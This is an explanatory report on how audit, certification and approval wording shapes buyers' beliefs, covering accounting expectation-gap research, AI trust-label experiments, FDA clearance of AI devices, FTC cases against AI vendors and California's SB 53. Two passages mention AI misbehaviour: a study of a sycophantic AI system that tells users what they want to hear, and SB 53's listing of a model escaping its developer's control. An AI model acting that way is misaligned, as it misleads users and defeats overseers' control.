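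This is the reverse of what accountants intend. Readers may do this because "reasonable" sounds lukewarm in everyday English, while "nothing has come to our attention" sounds like a clean result. That explanation is a guess, but Dilla and colleagues do conclude that slight changes in wording may be enough to make readers reverse the order of the two levels.

The most recent experiment suggests the opposite. *Investors’ Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) tested MBA and doctoral business students in Egypt, who reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance on all the main measures, including their willingness to invest. The experiment used a mixed design, in which each participant sees more than one version of at least one factor. If the students saw both levels of assurance, the difference would have been easier for them to notice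 than for an investor with a single report.

The evidence is mixed on whether readers can distinguish the two levels of assurance. They seem to do so best when a report, or the experiment itself, makes them compare the two. Negative phrasing alone is an unreliable signal, and a description of the work means little to readers who do not know what else the practitioner could have done.

People can also agree on the level of assurance and still disagree about who is responsible for what. Green and Li (2012), in *Evidence of an expectation gap for greenhouse gas emissions assurance*, surveyed shareholders, preparers of companies' emissions statements, and assurers. The groups differed fundamentally over the responsibilities of the assurer and of management, and over how reliable and useful the emissions statement was. The size of these differences also depended on whether the company was an emitter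 or a user of greenhouse gases. Similar assurance on a similar statement can therefore leave more disagreement in one industry than in another.

These problems affect a large share of sustainability reporting. Bhaskar and colleagues cite figures showing that about two-thirds of S&P 500 companies obtained some assurance on their 2023 sustainability reports, but fewer than one in ten reporting companies in the broader Russell 1000 chose reasonable assurance. European companies may also stay with limited assurance. According to Keslio, which publishes guides to sustainability reporting, a 2026 EU directive removed the European Commission's mandate to adopt standards for reasonable assurance.

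### Why the gap arises

The auditing profession has usually blamed the gap on readers' lack of knowledge, and some evidence supports this. In ACCA's survey, 46% of people who correctly described an auditor's role were content with auditors' present responsibility for fraud, compared with 18% of those who thought auditors verify the accuracy of accounts. This correlation does not prove that teaching people about audits would make them content. But Quick also lists studies from Ireland and Bangladesh in which students' misunderstandings shrank after they studied auditing.

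Quick's review includes a study of bank loan officers in Iran. Officers who knew more about accounting had a smaller expectation gap, but those with more accounting experience did not. Officers with a larger gap also tended to make worse lending decisions. The link to decisions matters because most surveys measure only beliefs, and a wrong belief about auditors may never affect a decision.

Knowledge of auditing closes only part of the gap. American students who had taken an auditing course still disagreed with professional auditors on many points. In the study from Bangladesh, lessons about accounting scandals even gave students some unreasonable expectations of auditors' responsibilities.

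Another explanation is that people rely on the auditor's name, or on the fact that an audit took place, and ignore the text. ACCA quotes the UK's competition authority as saying that "most people will never read an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts". ACCA's own survey fits this explanation. When ACCA asked what an audit report contains, no more than half of the respondents chose any single item on the list, even the audit opinion. Reliance on the fact of an audit would also explain why many investors in the survey by Bedard and colleagues wrongly believed that auditors had checked certain parts of an annual report.

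Experiments have produced mixed results on how much it matters who provides the assurance. Pflugrath, Roebuck and Simnett (2011) found that financial analysts in Australia, the US and the UK gave more credibility to a social responsibility report if a professional accountant had assured it. Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), in *Assurance of sustainability reports*, found that assurance made people think a sustainability report was more reliable, but neither the level of assurance nor the type of assurer had a significant effect by itself. People had more confidence when a leading accountancy firm provided reasonable assurance than when a specialist consultant did, but the type of assurer made no difference when the assurance was limited.

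The Egyptian students, by contrast, gave no significant weight to the type of assurer. They preferred reasonable assurance from a firm outside the audit profession to limited assurance from an audit firm. Reliance on names is therefore common but not universal, and it may be weaker when a report clearly states its level of assurance. Participants in all three experiments had a report in front of them, whereas an investor who never opens the report can rely only on the name.

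Both of these explanations attribute the error to the reader. The third is that the standards require too little of auditors, in which case people who want auditors to do more may understand audits well. This explanation deserves at least as much weight, since deficient standards made up half of the gap that Porter measured.

Quick reports two accounts of why standards lag behind. Tricker argued in 1982 that the public's expectations keep growing and the profession is slow to respond. Other critics see the profession's actions as partly self-interested, since it has largely regulated itself. ACCA concedes that some auditors may have used the public's ignorance as a reason to resist change, but says that this ignorance neither invalidates calls for auditors to do more nor excuses auditors who break existing rules.

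Auditors sometimes fail to meet auditing standards. International inspection results for 2014 to 2017, summarised by ACCA, show repeated failures in areas such as accounting estimates, where auditors did not properly consider evidence that contradicted management's assumptions. Readers who think auditors should do this work better are not misreading audit reports. New Zealand's financial markets regulator, the FMA, surveyed investors, directors and auditors, then told the profession that the gap in expectations was "yours to fulfil".

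It is harder to say which demands are reasonable, because better audits cost more. ACCA's respondents wanted auditors to do more but disagreed about whether they should get more money or time. The most popular answer on fees, a small increase, attracted only 34%. Some of the 70% who want audits to prevent company failures might change their minds if they knew the cost, and no fee would enable an auditor to save a company that has lost its customers.

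### How far this carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have measured the expectation gap for AI audits as Porter did for company accounts. There are surveys of what the public wants from AI assurance and arguments about what auditors should do, but neither shows how far buyers' beliefs about a particular AI audit differ from what the auditor established.

Some findings from accounting probably do apply to AI. A buyer who reads that outsiders "evaluated" a model for three weeks, like a shareholder who reads a list of procedures, doesn't know how much work a thorough check would take. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes grades of assurance that would help, but students in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment could rank two levels correctly and still misjudge the difference between them. Buyers may likewise see that AAL-1 is below AAL-3 without realising that an auditor at AAL-1 takes most of the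 company's statements about itself on trust. A buyer who recognises METR's name may also trust a light review of a document as much as eleven weeks of work inside a company.

Most of the sustainability experiments, however, used investors or students standing in for them, while many AI products are sold to organisations that employ security and procurement specialists, who can ask a vendor for the full report and question it. Professional investors did somewhat better than amateurs in the survey by Bedard and colleagues, so these buyers may also do better if they open the report. The anonymous accuser of Delve says quite a few large customers never opened theirs.

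The term "AI audit" also has no agreed meaning. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, a policy paper by a study group at the University of Tokyo, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) warn that people who use the term often make different assumptions. They differ on whether an audit covers the training data and outside software libraries or only the model, and on whether it takes place during development or after release. The group lists mismatched expectations about the assurance that AI audits offer as one reason such audits are difficult. Its conclusions are informed opinion rather than measurements, since they come from members' discussions and interviews with experts.

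Ema and colleagues point out that Japan had no legally required audit specifically for AI, so each auditor had to plan the purpose, scope and timing. An investor who misunderstands a financial audit can look up what the standards require. A buyer relying on a voluntary AI audit may have nothing to look up except the contract between the auditor and the company, which buyers will rarely see. It is hard to call the buyer's belief a misreading when no public standard defines what the audit means.

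Readers can also misread a report when they don't share the auditor's criteria. Ema and colleagues write that the parties need a shared definition of fairness before an auditor can check for it. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that 60 of the men and 40 of the women are able to do it. A hiring tool picks exactly those 100 people. It has made no mistakes, so an auditor who defines fairness as equal accuracy would call it fair. But it has selected women at two-thirds of the rate for men, and US regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. If the auditor writes "we found the tool to be fair", a reader who defines fairness as similar selection rates will believe something false about the tool, even though both are using the word in an ordinary sense.

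Researchers could not just repeat the accounting studies of the expectation gap with AI audits. To separate deficient standards from the rest of the gap, Porter needed a list of auditors' existing duties. Most AI audits have no such list, so almost every reasonable demand would count as a deficiency in the standards. Bhaskar and colleagues used experienced auditors as their benchmark, though they stress that the auditors' answers show what auditors believe and are not necessarily correct. It isn't clear who could serve as the benchmark for AI audits. A panel of METR evaluators, accountants who write SOC 2 reports and consultants who test hiring tools might disagree with one another as much as with the buyers.

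The conclusions of an AI audit can also go out of date as developers retrain the model or alter the software around it, whereas an accurate opinion on a company's 2025 accounts stays accurate because that year is over. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion that was right when the auditor reached it may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds.

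A buyer could thus fully understand an AI audit report in January and still hold a false belief about the product by March, if the product has changed. The three usual explanations don't quite fit this error, because the buyer knew enough, read the text instead of relying on the name, and may have had no complaint about the standard. There was little reason for the accounting surveys to cover such errors, since the figures in published accounts seldom change.

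A researcher could look for these misreadings by adapting the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues. Buyers and experienced AI auditors would read the same audit report, then rate their confidence in the version of the system that the auditor examined and in the version on sale today. If the buyers rated both versions similarly and the auditors did not, the difference would show how much of the gap between the two groups comes from updates, which no survey of financial audit can measure.

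## How labels and approval phrases change buyers' judgements

Buyers often see only a phrase such as "FDA-cleared" or a seal on a product page, whereas people in the accounting experiments had a report to read. Researchers have tested the effect of these phrases and seals by showing similar groups of people different versions of an advertisement or product description, then asking what they believe. The older experiments are about advertising and medicine, and most of those on AI date from 2023 or later.

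### "Up to 47%"

*Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim* (Hastak and Murphy, 2012) reports an experiment conducted for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on a window company's advertisement. The advertisement's main line was "PROVEN TO SAVE UP TO 47% ON YOUR HEATING AND COOLING BILLS!" Interviewers in five American shopping malls showed each of 360 homeowners one of three versions, chosen at random: one with the original line, one without "up to", and one that kept "up to" but added a box stating that the average owner saves about 25%. The interviewers took the advertisement away before asking questions, and the analysis covers the 344 people who could identify the product.

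| Response | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" with the 25% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the promised saving as 47%, without "up to" | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Thought the ad implied that about half of users or more would save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Own estimate of the average saving (mean) | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |
| Believed the company had done tests | 60.5% | 61.7% | 60.0% |

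Adding "up to" made little difference. The 13-point gap between the first two versions in the top row narrowly missed statistical significance, so a larger study might have found that the words made some people repeat the claim more carefully. But there was no sign that they lowered the number of users whom people expected to save 47%.

The box did not help much either. Only 30 of the 115 people who saw it could recall both the box and the 25% figure, and 43% of those 30 still thought the advertisement implied that about half of users or more would save 47%. Some of them may not have been confused, because if half of users saved 47% and the rest saved nothing, the average would be 23.5%, which is close to 25%. However, the box halved the share of people who personally believed that all or almost all users would save 47%, from 26% to 13%.

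The result about tests matters most for assurance claims. Some people agree with any statement an interviewer reads out, so Hastak and Murphy also asked about two things the advertisement had not promised, free installation and burglar-proof windows. Subtracting the average agreement with those statements left 45.8% who believed that the company had done tests. All three versions of the advertisement used the word "proven", so we can't tell from the study whether that word was responsible.

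The psychologist Richard Harris found a similar habit in 1977, when he played people mock commercials. They often accepted implied claims as if the commercials had stated them. Treating implications as statements works well enough in conversation, where most speakers are not choosing their words to mislead. The FTC used the window study to warn advertisers that many consumers are likely to expect the maximum saving.

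### "FDA-approved" and "breakthrough"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell. In 2011, Schwartz and Woloshin ran a randomised trial with 2,944 American adults and found that 39% believed the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs, and a quarter believed it approved only drugs without serious side effects. Both beliefs are wrong. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, so it can approve one that helps only modestly or has serious side effects.

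Participants also chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to lower cholesterol and the other shown to reduce heart attacks. Of the people who received no explanation, 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 71% of those who read a short note that lower cholesterol does not always mean fewer heart attacks. The note worked better than the box in the window advertisement, perhaps because readers learned why the difference in evidence mattered.

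The FDA calls a drug for a serious condition a "breakthrough therapy" if early evidence suggests it may be substantially better than existing treatments. The designation speeds up development and review. In 2015, Krishnamurti and colleagues gave nearly 600 adults a description of a cancer drug. About a quarter of those who saw the word "breakthrough" thought the drug was very or completely effective, compared with about a tenth of those who saw the same facts without it.

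Professionals can be unsure of these terms too. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* (Herink, Johnston and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 226 American pharmacists in advanced clinical practice. Only 58.1% answered at least two of three questions about approval standards correctly. They did better on the breakthrough designation, at 78.1%, although fewer than a quarter said they were familiar with it.

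People may be right to expect more from a breakthrough drug. *Special FDA designations for drug development* summarises conflicting studies of the designation's first five years. One found high benefits in a sample of nine cancer drugs. Another compared 58 new drugs and found no significant difference between those with and without the designation. In a third, breakthrough drugs did significantly better on only two of four scales of clinical benefit. The word "breakthrough" therefore raised people's confidence by more than this early evidence could justify.

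### Certification labels for AI

Researchers began running similar studies on AI a few years ago. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) studied an existing Swiss seal, the Digital Trust Label. To get it, a company must pass an audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. In the study, 302 Swiss adults rated one high-stakes AI system, such as a tool for medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes system, such as a music recommender. They then learned about the label and rated the same systems again as labelled products.

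On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust in the high-stakes systems was 49 without the label and 58 with it, and willingness to use them rose from 53 to 61. For the low-stakes systems, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76. Everyone rated the systems both without and with the label, so some people may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers expected.

Even if the whole increase was real, the label could justify only part of it, because it includes no measure of how often an AI system gives the right answer. A patient would want to know that most about a diagnostic tool. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski et al. interviewed separately noticed this and warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

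The interviews also tested whether people understood the label's criteria, which few other studies have done. Eleven of the 12 people said the definition of security matched what they had in mind, but only two said the same about "fair user interaction", which covers matters such as equal treatment of users and price discrimination based on their data. Twelve people are too few for reliable percentages, but a buyer could easily mistake that phrase for a finding that an AI system's decisions are fair.

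de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used a stronger design in which different people saw the labelled and unlabelled versions. In two experiments, with 128 and 232 people, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system called MyJob to screen applications. Those who saw a certification label trusted the system more and were more willing to use it.

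The second experiment also compared a plain label with one that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. On a seven-point scale, the plain label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.1 points and the label with the list raised it by 2.6. The list shows readers what a certifier looked for, but not how the certifier checked or how well the system did.

Most participants in those experiments were young people recruited through social media and direct messages. The third experiment used 846 people chosen to resemble the UK population, and the effects were smaller. Average trust in the system's competence was 5.1 with the label and 4.3 without it, and average intention to use the system was 4.0 with the label and 3.4 without it. The label had about the same effect for high-stakes and low-stakes systems, whereas Scharowski et al. found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

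The label also raised what psychologists call affective trust, from 3.8 to 4.7. One statement on this scale was "MyJob cares about my well-being". A panel of experts can check whether a company protects applicants' data, but this check would not show that the company's software cares about applicants.

### Products without a label

A label on one product can also lower people's opinion of another product that doesn't have one. In the third experiment, each person rated two systems. People who saw a label on only one system gave the other an average of 3.9 for competence, compared with 4.2 from people who saw no labels. Seeing the label also made people slightly less willing to use the unlabelled system.

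This result needs to be replicated. Half of the participants saw the unlabelled system first, before the label on the other one could have influenced them, yet the researchers found no sign that the order mattered. They also told participants that the unlabelled system had "not received a certification label", which vendors seldom announce.

For *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German speakers pictures of fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label, with red for low trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and green for high. Trust, acceptance, intention to use and the price people said they would pay all rose with the level on the label. People rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones, so they may assume a product is average when nobody draws attention to the missing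 label.

If buyers behave like this in practice, only vendors confident of a green label have a good commercial reason to apply, unless the law requires everyone to take part. A red label would leave a vendor worse off than staying out of the scheme, and a yellow one would bring no benefit.

Pfeuffer assigned the colours to products at random and told participants nothing about the thresholds behind them. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly nonetheless responded more strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red ones less. That response could have been reasonable, since the instructions described the levels as real ratings against seven criteria.

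*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among those who trusted the issuing institution. Trust in the issuer may partly explain why de Almeida and colleagues got such clear results, since their third experiment described an award by a specialised foundation after a panel of experts had verified the system. A small badge on a real product page may come with no such explanation. Participants in the Wischnewski study also wanted verification most, even though seals for verification were the ones they understood least.

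### Whether the extra trust was warranted

In most of these experiments the AI systems did not exist, so nobody could compare people's trust with how well the systems worked. A useful label would raise trust in good systems but not in bad ones. When a label raises trust in a fictional system, researchers can't tell whether the label is useful or misleading.

According to a research summary on OwnYourAI, a commercial website, certification gave people high expectations of a system, so they were more disappointed when a certified system proved unreliable, and their trust fell more sharply. A website's summary is weaker evidence than the study itself, but the pattern is plausible. If it holds, experience can correct a misleading seal, provided that users can see the mistakes. But a company that uses AI to screen job applicants may never learn about the good candidates it rejected.

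Most of the studies also measured what people said they would do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) shows why that matters. The researchers randomly assigned 2,610 people to four groups, all of which used a sycophantic AI system, which tends to tell users what they want to hear. One group saw no label. The others saw a notice that the system was AI, a warning about sycophancy, or a warning about sycophancy and its effects.

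The two warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the system. Trust in its morality, for example, fell by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings had little effect on how far the system's advice swayed people, and the basic notice had no detectable effect on anything measured. Similarly, a certification seal could raise trust scores without changing behaviour much. Trust ratings don't measure whether a seal leads people to buy a worse product or check it less carefully, which is what matters to a buyer.

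### Marketing and clearance for AI medical devices

In medicine, real marketing can be compared with a regulator's records. Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the FDA then "clears" it. "Approved" strictly applies to devices that go through a more demanding route called premarket approval.

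Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the marketing of 119 devices with their public clearance summaries. The devices had substantial software and received 510(k) clearance from November 2021 to March 2022. The marketing was consistent with the summary for 96 devices (80.7%). Another 15 (12.6%) were "discrepant", meaning that the marketing mentioned AI or used related terms but the summary did not mention AI and the device was missing from the FDA's list of AI devices. The remaining eight (6.7%) were "contentious" because the marketing only hinted at AI with words such as "smart".

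NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain, was one device whose marketing did not match its clearance summary. The marketing promised "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics", but the summary mentioned an algorithm without discussing AI.

The overall figure makes the marketing look better supported than it was, because for 52 of the 96 consistent devices, neither document mentioned AI. Excluding those 52 devices from the full sample leaves 67 whose marketing claimed or hinted at AI. For 23 of them (34%), the clearance records did not support this.

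Clark and colleagues' definition could also exaggerate the problem. They counted "algorithm" as AI-related language, although all software uses algorithms, and the FDA may have reviewed a device's AI even if the summary does not mention it. They stress that they are not accusing developers of selling unsafe devices. They also did not ask doctors or hospitals what they had understood from the marketing, so the study measures only its wording.

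Accurate marketing can still leave buyers too confident in FDA clearance itself. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public documents for 691 AI devices from 1995 to 2023. Only three had gone through premarket approval, so "FDA-approved AI" would have been strictly correct for fewer than one in 200. The documents included study details for 53.3% of the devices and a bias assessment for 8.7%. Six devices had a randomised clinical trial.

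A more recent review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covers every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. The researchers relied on automated searches and on trial links in FDA summaries, so they may have missed some trials, though probably not hundreds. A hospital can usually take "FDA-cleared" to mean that the FDA accepted the maker's comparison with an older device, but it needs other evidence that patients do better when doctors use the new one.

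### How organisations turn a phrase into a yes or no

Hospitals, banks and public bodies employ staff to check suppliers, but their procedures often reduce an assurance claim to a single word. These buyers may therefore be no better than shoppers at resisting the influence of a seal.

A buyer's security team usually sends the vendor a questionnaire, which can run to hundreds of questions. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a widely used one that asks vendors to answer yes, no or not applicable and to explain how they meet each item. Suppose a buyer writes a shorter version without the explanations and asks, "Do you hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification?" A vendor can answer yes whether its certificate covers the product being sold or a different one. A vendor that has tested its product thoroughly but never applied for a certificate has to answer no. If the buyer gives ten points for each yes,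 a vendor certified only for a different product scores higher on this question than the vendor that did the testing.

Looser phrases leave out even more information. The two imaginary companies described earlier both truthfully claimed alignment with NIST's framework, one with 24 of its 72 outcomes and the other with 68. If a buyer asks in a questionnaire whether the vendor follows a recognised framework for AI risk, both will answer yes, and the buyer's records will show no difference between them.

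Many vendors now answer common questions in advance on a trust centre, a web page that collects their certificates, policies and audit reports. Anyone can see the badges, but a buyer usually has to request a SOC 2 report and agree to keep it confidential. Vendors have good reason to restrict a document that describes their defences, but this makes the evidence harder for buyers to reach than the conclusion.

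Public authorities may require a certificate from every bidder, which can exclude those without one, or award points for having one. Officials like such conditions because they are easy to apply and to defend if a losing bidder complains. European Union rules generally require authorities to accept equivalent certificates too, which is fairer but requires someone to judge what is equivalent. Unless the tender also asks for the scope statement, a bidder can meet the condition with a certificate for the wrong product.

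These shortcuts make sense because a team with hundreds of suppliers can't read every report in full, and a quick filter leaves more time for the products that could do the most harm. The filter causes problems when nobody goes on to read the documents behind the answers, even for those products.

How often that happens is largely unknown. Delve's anonymous accuser, deepdelver, recalled that several large customers never opened its SOC 2 report, but this is one person's memory of one company. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) draws on interviews with practitioners about AI labels and who should issue them. Such interviews can show what professionals think of labels, but people may describe their own checks as more thorough than they are. Better evidence may already exist, because trust centres can record who downloads each document, and vendors could use those records to count how many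 customers bought a product without opening the report.

Research on public-sector AI purchasing also relies heavily on interviews. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven American cities and found that purchasing rules written long before modern AI still shape which tools a city buys and who has power over them. Cities can also acquire AI outside formal bidding, for instance through small purchases or free tools, and an official may then see the vendor's web page but never send a questionnaire.

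## How regulators and courts interpret the wording

The law gives some protection to buyers who rely on a badge or a "yes" in a questionnaire. US regulators judge a claim mainly by what it leads people to believe, so a company can break the law with a literally true sentence.

### The US test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

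The FTC looks at a statement's net impression, the overall message a reasonable reader takes from it. In advertisements about children's need for calcium in the 1980s, Kraft said it made each cheese slice from five ounces of milk. This was true, but processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements implied a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1992. The court also accepted that the FTC could work out an implied message from the advertisement itself, without surveying consumers.

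A reasonable consumer is a typical member of the audience the company is addressing. A claim might therefore be acceptable when aimed at hospital technology managers but not when aimed at patients. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways, the company is responsible for both, even if it intended only the true one. A claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material.

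Before a company makes an objective claim, it needs a reasonable basis for it. A vendor that advertises "99% accurate" in March but first tests the product in May has broken this rule, even if the figure turns out to be correct. If a company mentions a particular kind of support, such as independent tests, it must have at least that support. Otherwise, the amount of evidence it needs depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect.

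Vague praise mostly falls outside the test, because nobody can prove it true or false. Lawyers call it puffery, and courts have applied the term to statements that sound like assurance. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer over its general statements about its efforts to comply with the law, after regulators found serious failures in its Medicare business. The federal appeals court in New York ruled for the insurer and called the language in its code of ethics "a textbook example of puffery". *Singh* was a securities case, so it does not bind the FTC, but a vendor that says only that it "takes AI safety seriously" could probably rely on similar reasoning.

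### One phrase from each family

The table applies the FTC's test to five imaginary claims. The readings in the middle column are guesses, since no US court or agency appears to have ruled on these phrases.

| Claim | What a reasonable buyer might believe | What the vendor would need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| "Our AI governance programme is aligned with NIST's framework" | The programme covers most of the framework, including testing | A comparison that found matches across all four functions |
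| "Our chatbot is ISO/IEC 42001 certified" | A certifier checked the chatbot | An outside body's assessment of the chatbot itself |
| "Independent experts assessed our model before release" | The experts saw enough to judge the model and found no serious problem | A report from the experts that supports both beliefs |
| "Our hiring tool has passed an independent bias audit" | The tool met a standard of fairness | An audit with a passing score, which New York City's law does not set |
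| "We are committed to holding back dangerous models until our safeguards are ready" | The company will do this whatever its competitors do | A real intention to do so, and no important exceptions in the small print |

The second and fourth claims would probably be the easiest for a regulator to challenge, because the certificate's scope statement and New York City's public rules show how the claims differ from the evidence. The first would be much harder to challenge, because NIST sets no pass mark and the vendor could argue that the specialists who buy such software know how loosely companies use "aligned".

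The last claim is about the future, and a company can make it in good faith and later change its mind. But the FTC has often acted against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which were also voluntary. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent, then rewrote its policy and rented out information collected under the old one. Customers had relied on the promise when they handed over their data, and they could not take the data back. A customer who chose an AI vendor for its safety policy is in a weaker position, because the vendor can point out that the customer is free to leave.

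### Companies that could not support their claims

Regulators have brought several cases over assurance wording, some of them about AI. The six described here were all settled without the companies admitting the main allegations, so no judge tested the evidence.

accessiBe sells a plug-in that uses AI to make websites usable by people with disabilities. It claimed that the plug-in could make any website compliant with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international technical standard. The FTC alleged in January 2025 that the plug-in had failed to fix basic parts of customers' sites, such as menus, headings, tables and images. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented reviews as independent when it had connections to the reviewers. accessiBe paid $1 million and may no longer claim that its automated products make websites compliant unless it has the evidence.

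The FTC's job was fairly easy because the guidelines contain specific criteria. An expert can open a customer's website and find an image without a text description, and one such failure disproves a claim about "any website".

According to the FTC's December 2024 complaint, IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, worked with "zero gender or racial bias", and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people and that IntelliVision had generated variants of those images to increase the number. In NIST tests, the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision paid nothing, but the order requires it to back any claim about accuracy or bias with competent and reliable testing, and to keep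 records of how it did the testing.

Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, wrote separately about the word "bias". He did not accept that unequal error rates always amount to bias. But because IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, he thought it had to be able to support every meaning consumers might reasonably give the word. The hiring tool described earlier made no mistakes but selected women at two-thirds of the rate for men, so its maker could show that it had no bias in one ordinary sense but not in another. Under Ferguson's approach, the maker would have to say which sense it meant.

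Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, a claim that the software almost never made up something serious. The Texas attorney general's office concluded in September 2024 that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied this and paid no penalty. For five years, if it advertises any such figure, it must either explain how it defines and calculates the figure or have an independent auditor support it.

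By the arithmetic in *R-BED*, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one severe error to be 95% confident of such a low rate. The result would also depend on what Pieces counted as "severe". With a narrow definition, the figure could be correct even if the summaries contained many errors that doctors would want to know about.

TRUSTe, which ran one of the best-known privacy seals on the internet, stated on its website that it rechecked every company with a seal each year. The FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and had let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000. The seal was misleading once TRUSTe stopped doing the checks it had advertised, so the FTC did not need to show that any website with the seal had mishandled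 data. A certifier of AI management systems that skipped its surveillance audits would face the same problem.

The other two cases came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which announced them together in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser, had told clients and the public that it used client data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed. The SEC found that it had no such system. Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used client data this way, but it kept making the claim until 2023. It paid $225,000. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", which the SEC found to be false, and paid $175,000. Investors could also have taken "regulated" to mean that the SEC had examined the company's AI, but the SEC does not approve an adviser's technology when the adviser registers.

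The six companies paid a total of $1.6 million. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on deception, but a company that later breaks its settlement order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. The publicity and the order may harm a small firm more than the payment does. Sums of this size would have little effect on a large AI company.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

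Companies published their safety frameworks voluntarily until January 2026, when the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, made them compulsory for the largest developers. The law applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights.

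The company still chooses most of the content. SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" each subject but sets no minimum safety standard. A developer could write that it uses outside assessors when it thinks they would help, and comply by doing only that. But a developer that writes "we will have outsiders test every model before release" and skips a test has broken state law, so the difference between "will" and "aim to" now matters in court as well as to readers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*.

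The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a court could come to interpret a developer's wording. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating both SB 53 and its own framework. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have decided for itself what the ambiguous sentence in the framework meant, but now a judge would decide if the attorney general sued.

The legal duty also applies only to the document that a company adopts as its framework under SB 53. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Readers cannot assume that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow a "we will" statement in the voluntary policy.

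SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans apply wherever the statement is made, including in interviews, blog posts and the framework itself.

An exception covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot significantly help anyone build a biological weapon, and an outside test later shows that it can. If the company had tested the model carefully and believed the results, the exception would probably protect it. If its staff had already seen worrying results, it would not have acted in good faith. If everyone believed the claim but nobody had tested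 it, the statement would be honest but probably not reasonable, so the exception would probably not apply. The FTC's test is stricter because an honest mistake can still be deceptive.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be a type the law lists, such as a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, or that a hiring tool is fair, falls under ordinary consumer law.

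Some of the law's requirements address problems in vendors' wording. A large developer releasing a new frontier model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, so it can no longer say only that the model was "independently assessed". It does not have to disclose the terms of the evaluators' access. If it redacts a document, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. It can revise its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

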